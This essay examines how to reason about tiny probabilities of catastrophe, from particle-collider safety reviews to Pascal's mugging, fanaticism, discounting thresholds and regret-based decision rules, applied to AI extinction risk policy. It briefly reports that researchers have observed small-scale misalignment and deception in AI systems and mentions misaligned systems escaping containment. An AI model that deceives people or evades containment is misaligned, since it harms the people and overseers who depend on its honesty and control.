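The Moon's survival was weak evidence that the collider was safe. In the original version of the review, the physicists reasoned that if the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's survival therefore shows that a catastrophe is not almost certain. The physicists described a limit of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but if the collider had that chance of destroying the Earth, only about one such strangelet should have formed on the Moon, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving.

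They withdrew that description after Kent criticised it, and added that they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. After they refined their calculations, their most cautious limit was one in 100,000. With six billion people alive, a risk that large would amount to 60,000 expected deaths. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, had declared the experiments safe "beyond reasonable doubt" with a limit of one in 50 million, which still allows for 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

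Kent also stressed that these figures were upper limits, not estimates. The evidence was compatible with zero risk, and if physicists' theories were correct, the risk was exactly zero. People can also mistake an upper limit for an estimate when they discuss AI, since failing to show that a risk is below 5% does not show that it is 5%.

The limits were only as reliable as the reasoning behind them. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the second group's argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far more than the risk it was supposed to limit.

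Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) also pointed out, in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, that the Earth's long survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. They instead used the date the Earth formed. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed earlier than ours, and from the Earth's late formation they derived an upper limit of one in a trillion a year on the risk from accelerators.

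Ord and colleagues treat this as a case where experts missed a flaw that others then corrected, though they warn that the correction could also be flawed. Kent thinks it is, because if strangelets or black holes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to last until life evolves as one that forms early. The date of the Earth's formation would then give no information about the rate, he argues in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*.

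Physicists took more precautions against their own mistakes with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced as many collisions as about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes on the Earth, and 10³¹ in the visible universe. Critics were worried because new particles produced by cosmic rays fly off at high speed, while those produced in a collider can move slowly enough for the Earth to capture. The reviewers therefore added further arguments. They expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost immediately. If it did not, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would already have trapped billions like it without harm. If it neither evaporated nor carried a charge, dense stars such as white dwarfs would have trapped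 similar ones, and those stars still exist.

There is danger only if all of these arguments fail, so together they are much stronger than any one of them, provided they do not share a mistake. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but still thought that the safety case should not settle the question. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being unsound. Running the collider would then be acceptable only if the risk of disaster, given an unsound case, were below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for assuming that.

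This seems too demanding, because a hole in an argument for safety is not a positive reason to expect a disaster. Jaffe and colleagues had made this point about gaps in their own evidence, noting that the odd assumptions that would defeat the argument from the Moon would not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. Ord and his co-authors similarly argue that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

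Some physicists claimed more certainty than an argument can provide. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the Large Hadron Collider's reviewers, spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A theory may imply a figure that small, but nobody can be sure enough that the theory is right to use that figure as the overall estimate.

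The case for a very low estimate of AI risk is weaker than the physicists' case. They had well-tested theories, and the Moon and stars had already survived something like their experiment. There are no earlier superintelligent systems that turned out to be harmless. Danger is also more plausible in the AI case if the reassuring argument fails, since researchers have already seen misalignment and some deception on a small scale. Both points count against an estimate as low as one in a hundred thousand, but they do not establish one as high as 5%.

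### Why a high estimate may need to come down

Holden Karnofsky's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* (2011) argues that people should combine a rough estimate with their prior, meaning what they expected before seeing it, and stay closer to the prior when the estimate is less reliable. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was mainly concerned with claims about how much good a donation does, but his argument gives a reason to distrust striking estimates in general. *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), a philosopher's commentary, applies it to catastrophes, arguing that a well-established chance of an asteroid impact should keep nearly its full weight, while a rough guess about a futuristic technology should hardly change anyone's mind.

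In the simplest version, both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, and

adjusted estimate = prior + w × (new estimate − prior),

where w is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Variance is the square of the typical spread. For probabilities that differ by factors of thousands, it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. Suppose an official's prior is one in a hundred thousand, and then a forecaster says 5%.

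| Typical error in the forecast, compared with the spread of the prior | Weight on the forecast (w) | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One third as large | 90% | 2.1% |
| Equal | 50% | 0.07% |
| Three times as large | 10% | One in 43,000 |

An official who considers the forecast very unreliable therefore ends up with a risk too low to justify even preparation at the earlier prices. But the result depends heavily on the prior, and choosing a prior involves the old problem of which reference class to use. The formula also raises estimates that are below the prior. Someone who starts at 1% and reads an estimate of one in a billion in a report should end up between the two, for much the same reason that Ord and colleagues give.

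Selection can exaggerate a danger even when estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Imagine ten dangers that each have a true risk of 0.1%. Each estimate is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. If a government concentrates on the danger with the highest estimate, it has a 98% chance of picking one whose risk was overestimated tenfold. This is the optimizer's curse, and Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) observes that it can affect informal comparisons as well as explicit calculations. People who want reassurance and pick the most comforting assessment will tend to pick one that is too low. Kent complained that the managers of experimental facilities chose the scientists who assessed the facilities' safety.

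The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a higher estimate of existential risk need not make reducing that risk more valuable to future generations. In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity can then expect (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is 99 if the risk is 1% but only four if it is 20%. Halving the risk for this century alone adds half a century to that expectation in both cases. The gain is the same because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future that survivors can expect. Anyone who claims that reducing a high risk would bring enormous benefits to future generations therefore needs a reason to think that the danger will soon fall. The objection doesn't affect calculations that count only people alive today.

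### Two ways to average

A government that finds the worried and the sceptical official equally credible might average their estimates. The arithmetic mean of 5% and one in a hundred thousand is 2.5%. The geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, is

√(0.05 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%.

Restriction was worth its cost at 2.5% but not at 0.07%, so the choice of average can decide the policy.

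Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, relied on the geometric mean to argue that the danger is smaller than people think. Bates asked 42 people, most of them interested in existential risk, for the probability of each of six steps towards a catastrophe, such as alignment proving difficult and people failing to contain a misaligned system. A computer picked one answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6% and the arithmetic mean was 9.65%. (Bates averaged odds instead of probabilities, so that an answer of 1% and an answer of 99% balance out at 50%.)

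The gap arises because one low answer can outweigh several high ones. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. Changing one of them to 10% brings the result below 1%, while changing it to 100% raises it only to about 8%.

Readers in the online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that 1.6% could not be the overall probability, because Bates's own figures gave a 7.6% chance that the true risk was above 35%. That possibility alone adds at least 2.66% (7.6% × 35%) to the overall probability. One critic gave the example of a bet that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss earns $5 on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds would put the chance of winning at only about 9% and turn the bet down.

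The arithmetic mean is therefore right when each number describes a way the world might be and nobody knows which is correct. The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining opinions from people judging the same evidence. If one forecaster is ten times too high and another is ten times too low, their geometric mean is right, while their arithmetic mean is about five times too high. Even some of Bates's critics accepted this use. One suggested taking the geometric mean of experts' answers to each question, then taking an arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty before deciding how to act.

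A single outlier can distort either average. If nine forecasters say one in a million and the tenth says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 5%. If nine say 1% and the tenth says one in a trillion, the geometric mean is 0.1%. When Bates removed the lowest 10% of the answers at a reader's suggestion, the 1.6% estimate rose to about 7%. A few very low answers, possibly from people who had not thought hard about the question, had pulled the estimate down sharply.

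Bates accepted that people could reasonably prefer the arithmetic mean, but argued that the spread of possible risks mattered more than any average, because people should first find out whether their risk is high or low. This is the earlier argument for researching a doubtful danger. Critics doubted that the survey could support it, because a wide spread of answers may reflect differences of opinion rather than facts about AI that research could uncover.

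The arithmetic mean suits the two officials better because they disagree about how the world works, not just about how to read the same data. Their weights can differ. If the worried official has a 10% chance of being right, the average is 0.5%, and if the chance is 1%, the average is 0.05%. This is the formula of Ord and colleagues again, with the weight on the worried official as the chance that the reassuring argument is wrong. A government that acts on the geometric mean of 0.07% is in effect giving the worried official a 1.4% chance of being right. That weight might be correct, but the choice of average is not evidence for it.

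## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

Some critics object to calculating with small chances of extinction, whichever average a government uses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare one version of this reasoning to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they doubt that God exists, because a believer might gain eternal happiness. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Similarly, some people argue that because extinction would prevent an unimaginable number of future lives, avoiding it should always be everyone's top priority.

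The comparison involves two separate claims, that the probability is tiny and that the stakes are unlimited. Neither is true of a 5% risk to people alive now. A 5% chance is slightly less than the chance of rolling an 11 with two dice, and the possible loss of about eight billion lives is enormous but finite. A one-in-a-hundred-thousand risk does have a small probability, but its stakes are still finite unless someone adds future generations without limit.

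Narayanan and Kapoor have a different objection to calculations that count only people alive today. They argue that the probabilities are too poorly supported to justify drastic measures. This objection would apply equally to a poorly supported estimate of 30%, which is too high to be called Pascalian.

### Pascal's mugging

The problem can arise without infinite rewards, as Bostrom showed in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which drew on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a version in which a stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If the money is worth one happy day to the victim, paying has a positive expected value when the chance that the stranger is honest is above one in a thousand quadrillion. If the victim thinks the chance is lower,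 the stranger can promise more.

The mugger's victim can refuse to pay if the probability they assign to the promise falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. Otherwise, a victim who puts no limit on the value of extra happy days will have to pay once the promise is large enough. The mugger can always promise more, but if a government counts only people now alive, those who warn about AI cannot raise the stakes beyond the deaths of all of them. At a probability of one in ten billion, a disaster that killed everyone would amount to less than one expected death.

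### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any certain modest one. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives the example of a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. The first would certainly use the money to save a person from malaria. The second is studying how to run human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future, and the donation has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. A fanatic would fund the research even if that chance were only one in 10¹⁰⁰, and would also do so for a finite number of lives if the number were large enough.

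Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong, but distrusts that intuition because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how a series of apparently sensible choices leads to a fanatical one. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. He keeps making such offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

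| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| About 11,500 | 10¹¹⁵⁰⁰ | One in a hundred thousand |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Each ticket seems better than the one before it. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A should be better than C, a principle called transitivity. The last ticket should therefore be better than the first, although anyone who accepts it will almost certainly die that night.

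Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has at least one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, their word for fanatical, and recommend all the trades. It can be timid and reject at least one of them, so that at some point no number of extra years can make up for a very slight fall in probability. Or it can give up transitivity, an option they mostly leave to other philosophers.

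Wilkinson has a further argument against timidity. Suppose someone would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives. If they would still take that chance over preventing one headache for certain, their preferences depend on scale, because multiplying everything at stake by the same number can reverse their choice. But if they would rather prevent the headache, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities where the greatest imaginable benefit at the lower probability would be no better than the smallest benefit at the higher one.

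Recklessness has costs too. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. A fanatic therefore values the game more than any prize it can pay.

Kosonen explains in *Expected Value Fanaticism* how a trader can exploit this. Suppose the fanatic already has a ticket for a game that pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game. Whatever prize he wins, he will then give it up, along with $100, to play the ordinary St Petersburg game instead. He can foresee this, so he will pay $50 now to prevent the offer, although he could have kept his ticket for nothing by refusing both trades. Beckstead and Thomas add that anyone who is reckless about finite rewards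 will also pursue any chance of an infinite one, which brings back Pascal's original wager.

Other arguments for fanaticism rely on the principle that uncertainty about distant places we cannot affect should not change what we do here. But according to Kosonen, Russell has shown that the general form of this principle contradicts another principle fanatics use, that an option is better if it gives a better chance of reaching each level of value. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines Wilkinson's arguments and those of Beckstead and Thomas. Kosonen considers the debate unresolved.

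A government does not need to wait for philosophers to settle whether very small probabilities may be ignored. It can act on a chance of one in a hundred thousand and still refuse to act on a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, just as someone can accept the devil's first trade and refuse the last.

### Counting small probabilities as zero

The oldest way to avoid fanaticism is to set a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people ignore a risk however large the potential harm. In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero to solve the St Petersburg paradox. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. His definition, quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, is that people should treat small probabilities as zero before calculating expected utility. The definition does not include a numerical threshold.

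In 1777, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed that people could treat a probability of one in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that this was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and that such men do not worry about it. But a man who faced this risk every day would have about a 3.5% chance of dying within a year, which he might well want to insure against.

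The philosopher Nicholas Smith reached a similar conclusion in his 2014 paper *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* He argues that nobody can estimate probabilities with perfect precision, so rules for making decisions have to allow a margin of error. Everyone accepts that people can ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, so on his view they should also be able to ignore one whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of its own. People could then ignore any outcome with a probability below twice the original margin, then three times, and eventually they could ignore every outcome.

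Smith's preferred version avoids some of this trouble by letting the margin depend on the decision. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, he can set the margin below the probability of the least likely one, so that no outcome is ignored. This version does not rule out fanaticism, and it does not justify a government's ignoring the sceptical official's probability of one in a hundred thousand.

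| Proposal | Threshold | Is one in a hundred thousand ignored? |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | One in 10,000 | Yes |
| Beckstead and Thomas's illustration | One in a hundred thousand | It is exactly on the threshold |
| Smith's preferred version | Below the least likely outcome, if there are finitely many | No |
| Monton's definition | No number | The definition does not settle it |

A 5% risk is 500 times Buffon's threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the temptation to disregard probabilities of around 10⁻²⁰. A probability of one in a hundred thousand is a quadrillion times greater. A critic could therefore disregard probabilities as small as the post's and still have no reason to ignore either official's estimate.

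Monton also argues that expected value is a poor guide because people only live once. Somebody who makes the same bet thousands of times will probably do about as well as its expected value suggests, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-trillion bet until they can expect to win. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, so long shots should eventually succeed for the world as a whole. This answer is weaker for extinction, because humanity cannot recover from it and try again.

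In Kosonen's example, even repeating a gamble many times does not make it likely to succeed. Every fifty years, Satan offers humanity a coin toss that could bring a vast number of happy planets but will otherwise cause fifty years of torment. The coin is so biased that humanity will almost certainly lose all 20 million tosses, yet the prize is large enough to give each toss a positive expected value. The example is a good reason to doubt expected value when success is almost impossible. It is a weaker reason to ignore a danger with a probability of one in a hundred thousand, because a government that faces dozens of such dangers each decade has a real chance of experiencing one.

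Any fixed threshold also exaggerates the value of a small change in probability that crosses it. Suppose a government uses Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 and can reduce the chance of extinction from one in 9,900 to one in 10,100. If the loss of the American population is valued at $3.4 quadrillion, this reduces the expected loss by about $6.8 billion. But because the danger then falls below the threshold, the government would count the entire original expected loss of $343 billion as saved, about 50 times too much. It would also see no value in reducing the danger further.

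People who use a threshold also have to decide whether it applies to the probability of the catastrophe or to the probability that a measure will prevent it. If the risk of a catastrophe is 5%, one citizen's donation may have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. If all citizens ignore such a small chance, nobody donates, even if their combined donations would have removed much of the risk. Kosonen discusses this conflict between what each person should do and what the group should do. This conflict is less of a problem for a government, which can consider the effect of the whole programme.

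### Splitting a danger until it disappears

A threshold can make a large danger vanish if someone describes it in enough detail. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and an analyst divides it by the year in which it happens, the company that built the system and the way the system takes control. With 50 years, 10 companies and 10 methods, there are 5,000 scenarios, of which at most one can happen. If they are equally likely, each has a probability of

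0.05 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00001,

or one in a hundred thousand. A government that used Buffon's threshold would ignore every scenario and conclude that there was no danger. It would have kept the full 5% if the analyst had written only "an AI catastrophe".

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any method of ignoring improbable states must depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Twenty unrelated dangers, each with a probability of one in 100,000, are individually below Buffon's threshold, but the probability that at least one of them occurs is about one in 5,000, which is above it.

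The obvious fix is to group scenarios that lead to the same harm. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses seat belts, which barely change the risk of one journey but make sense over a lifetime of driving. Similarly, a government could add up the probabilities of every scenario in which AI kills everyone. But it would need a rule for deciding which scenarios belong together. A catastrophe that killed seven billion people is not quite the same as one that killed eight billion, and if the government counted them separately, it could again split the risk into probabilities small enough to ignore.

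Beckstead and Thomas propose a better fix, which they call tail discounting. The government ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends of the ranking except to break ties. Suppose the 5,000 AI scenarios kill slightly different numbers of people. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the government ignores about the ten worst, but the other 4,990 still count, with a combined probability of 4.99%. Splitting the scenarios further makes no difference, because the government applies the threshold to their combined probability.

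The drawback of tail discounting is its extreme sensitivity to small differences in probability near the threshold. A chance of saving billions of people that is just below the threshold counts as no better than a chance of saving one person that is just above it. It also treats a risk of extinction just below the threshold as less serious than a risk of a single death just above it. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that any threshold can exclude only the objectionable long shots. They point out that if the threshold is 0.00001, a person will still give up any certain benefit for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize.

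Another repair, which Monton considers, uses small probabilities only to break ties. A government could then remove a very unlikely danger if doing so cost nothing and had no other disadvantage. But almost every measure costs something, so this rarely helps. On another view, which Kosonen calls knowledge-based discounting, a person may ignore only the outcomes they know will not happen. This would solve the splitting problem for someone who knew that AI could not cause a catastrophe, but they would then have no reason to estimate the risk at one in a hundred thousand.

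Ignoring unlikely outcomes also fails when every outcome is unlikely. If a raffle has a million tickets and each wins a different prize, no single result has more than a one-in-a-million chance, yet the raffle may be well worth entering. A defender of discounting therefore needs a procedure that keeps outcomes like these but removes the ones that lead to fanatical choices. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that one kind of procedure brings those choices back. Kosonen adds in the thesis that people who discount small probabilities are, like fanatics, vulnerable to a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

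Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues from the limits of human knowledge that very small probabilities may be treated as zero. But zero need not be the best estimate just because nobody can reliably distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a trillion. Ord and colleagues' argument about model error suggests that doubt about a very low estimate should often raise it.

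### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

A theory can also avoid fanaticism by using bounded utility, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be. Once an outcome is close to the limit, making it larger hardly changes its utility, so a tiny probability of it cannot dominate the calculation. Kosonen notes that the usual axioms of expected utility theory require such limits, and many economists accept them.

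The limit can lead a government to risk a larger catastrophe rather than accept a smaller one that is certain. Suppose it scores the harm from *n* billion deaths as *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. One billion deaths score 0.5, and eight billion score about 0.89. The government would prefer a 50% chance that everyone dies, which scores about 0.44, to the certain death of one billion people, although the gamble would kill four billion people on average. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk-taking especially implausible.

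An upper limit on utility causes problems as well. It is meant to discourage bets on unlikely possibilities, but it can also make such a bet the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that life was always good but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the upper limit, and a benefit to everyone alive would add almost nothing. It could therefore be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

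It also makes present decisions depend on events that nobody can change. Wilkinson adapts an old objection that a government should not have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whom to help today. Their happiness could change the decision if their lives bring the world's total closer to the limit.

A higher limit makes these problems less likely to affect real choices, but as Kosonen observes, it also permits choices that seem fanatical. The limit also does little to justify setting aside a danger to people alive now. If it is high enough for the eight-billionth death to count almost as much as the first, a 5% risk of extinction still justifies nearly as much spending as it would without a limit.

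### Why regulators ignore some small risks

Regulators already use thresholds for small risks to individuals. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules for cleaning up toxic waste sites, an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in a million is the usual starting point, and the agency generally accepts risks of up to one in 10,000. A risk of one in 100,000 is within that range, though ten times the starting point. A comparison with AI risk has to use the same period, because a yearly risk of one in 100,000 adds up to nearly 0.1% over a century.

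Ignoring a one-in-a-million risk often makes sense because few people face it. If 10,000 people living near a waste site each face such a risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.01. At $10 million a life, removing the risk is worth $100,000, which may not pay for a proper investigation. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 340 million Americans will die, the expected number of deaths is 340, and removing the risk is worth $3.4 billion.

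A food additive that gave every American a separate one-in-a-million risk of death would cause 340 expected deaths, the same as a one-in-a-million risk of an event that killed all Americans at once. The additive would probably kill close to 340 people, and the survivors could notice the harm, compensate families and ban it. The event would most likely kill nobody, so people may take their survival as evidence that they were safe. If it did happen, none of them would be left to correct the mistake.

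Some regulators treat accidents with many victims separately. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, sets limits on the risk to an individual and has a separate test for accidents that could kill 50 or more people. These rules were designed for hazards such as chemical plants, where engineers can estimate how often equipment fails, so a government could not simply apply the same numbers to AI.

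A threshold for a danger to everyone could instead depend on the cost of the cheapest useful response. If a $10 million inquiry could remove the whole danger, it would be worth paying for at any risk above one in 340 million. If it could remove only a thousandth of the danger, the threshold would rise to one in 340,000, which is still below the sceptical official's estimate.

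## Decision rules that do not need a single probability

The sceptical official's one in a hundred thousand and the worried official's 5% lead to opposite policies, and nobody can show which number is right. A government could decline to choose between them and look for a measure that makes sense across the whole range. Philosophers call a range like this an imprecise probability. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, cite the philosopher James M. Joyce, who thinks even a perfectly rational person will sometimes have no exact probability, because the evidence is too incomplete to support one.

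### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule of this kind, the precautionary principle, comes from environmental policy. In 1998 a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established scientifically" (quoted in *Precautionary principle*). For AI, this would mean that governments should not wait for proof that misalignment can cause a catastrophe. The statement does not specify how much evidence justifies precautions or how much to spend on them.

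The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions. A country that restricts AI may lose medical treatments or weaken its defences against hackers, and nobody can prove that it won't, so the principle forbids the restriction as well as the AI. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers.

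In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when the precautionary principle applies, using Rawls's conditions for choosing the option with the best worst outcome. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also required the outcomes to be realistic, so that nobody could use the principle to ban something because of a far-fetched fear.

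Catastrophic misalignment meets Gardiner's first condition if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the forecasts, and extinction is clearly unacceptable. But many people care a good deal about the growth and medicine they might lose under a restriction. The restriction in the two-measure example also doesn't guarantee a minimum, because it removes only half the risk. The danger must also be realistic, and the two sides already disagree about whether it is. Gardiner's conditions would fit a measure that removed nearly all the danger while giving up little, but nobody has found one.

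Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers Sunstein by requiring precautions to be proportionate. No version of the principle may recommend a precaution that it would also forbid, and people should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that remain. Suppose a government's rule is to act against any catastrophe that has a plausible mechanism. If restricting AI could also plausibly cause a catastrophe, the government cannot use that rule to justify the restriction. It has to demand stronger evidence of danger or choose a measure that is unlikely to cause a disaster, such as incident reporting. Steel's reply therefore stops the principle from forbidding everything, but it supports preparation more clearly than restriction.

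Martin Peterson showed that rules that always require the option with the lower chance of disaster are logically inconsistent with other conditions that seem reasonable. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his result to cases where people cannot state probabilities. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* disputes one of Peterson's conditions, which implies roughly that ordinary benefits can make up for a small enough increase in the chance of disaster. Without that condition, though, following such a rule can be very expensive. At a risk of one in a hundred thousand, the rule would require restriction over doing nothing, even though restriction would cost $5 trillion and save 1,700 American lives on average, or almost $3 billion a life.

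### The best worst case

People often avoid options whose probabilities they don't know, as a well-known thought experiment shows. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, all black or red, but nobody says how many there are of each. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people would rather bet on urn A, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because these people would have to believe that urn B contains fewer than 50 black balls and also fewer than 50 red ones.

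Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the preference by supposing that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value within that set. If someone thinks urn B may contain anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, the lowest expected value of a bet on either colour is $30, compared with $50 for urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions will choose as though following this rule. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that people don't mind hedging. Someone who likes bets on black and red equally in urn B should be at least as happy to let a fair coin choose the colour, since this gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

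The same rule applies to the two-measure example. The table shows the cost of each measure plus the expected loss that remains after the government takes it.

| Measure | Total if the risk is 0.001% | Total if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $34 billion | $170 trillion |
| Preparation | $41 billion | $153 trillion |
| Restriction | $5 trillion | $90 trillion |

Every measure does worst when the risk is 5%, so applying the rule means comparing them at that probability and choosing restriction. The sceptical official's estimate makes no difference. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine the range as a committee in which each member accepts one of the possible probabilities, and object that this rule lets the most pessimistic member decide. Someone who lost their freedom to develop AI under such a rule could reasonably ask why the most alarming estimate should determine the policy.

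A government that compared worst outcomes instead of worst probabilities would choose to do nothing, because the worst outcome under all three policies is that everybody dies, and doing nothing saves money. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad cases. People may be unable to state exact probabilities, or they may think that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Only the first is a reason to use the top of the probability range.

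### The least regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested another rule, which compares each measure with the best one available in the same circumstances. The difference is the government's regret. If the risk is 5%, restriction brings the total down to $90 trillion, so a government that did nothing would have a regret of $80 trillion. If the risk is one in a hundred thousand, doing nothing is best, and a government that restricted AI would have a regret of nearly the full $5 trillion it spent.

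| Measure | Regret if the risk is 0.001% | Regret if the risk is 5% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $80 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Preparation | $6.6 billion | $63 trillion | $63 trillion |
| Restriction | $5 trillion | $0 | $5 trillion |

Minimising the greatest regret also leads to restriction, because an unnecessary restriction wastes $5 trillion, while a government that prepares but does not restrict could end up $63 trillion worse off than it needed to be.

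The two rules can give different results. If the range ended at 0.5% instead of 5%, the worst-case rule would still lead to restriction, but the regret rule would lead to preparation, which would have a greatest regret of $1.8 trillion. With the bottom of the range fixed, the worst-case rule leads to restriction when the top is above about 0.37%, and the regret rule does so when it is above about 0.73%. So a government that uses these rules still has to argue about probabilities, because the result depends on which estimates it includes in the range.

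Regret also depends on which options people have thought of. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to speed up AI, which would add $70 trillion to the economy but triple the risk. At a risk of 5%, it would be by far the worst choice. At a risk of one in a hundred thousand, it would be the best, so the regret for every other measure would rise by about $70 trillion. The greatest regret would then be $75 trillion for restriction but only $70 trillion for preparation. Adding the programme would therefore change the recommended measure from restriction to preparation, even though the programme itself would never be recommended.

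### If restriction might backfire

Both rules favor restriction on the assumption that it works as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, write that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". They fear that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make catastrophic risks worse. If thousands of products relied on the same model, attackers could use one flaw against all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping models secret would also be poorly prepared if somebody stole one.

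Suppose restriction is as likely to raise the risk by half as to cut it by half, so that on average it leaves the risk unchanged.

| Measure | Total if the risk is 0.001% | Total if the risk is 5% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $34 billion | $170 trillion | $17 trillion |
| Preparation | $41 billion | $153 trillion | $6.6 billion |
| Restriction | $5 trillion | $175 trillion | $22 trillion |

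At a risk of 5%, preparation is now the best of the three options, and it is also the best choice under both rules. Restriction is now the worst, even for someone who accepts the worried official's estimate.

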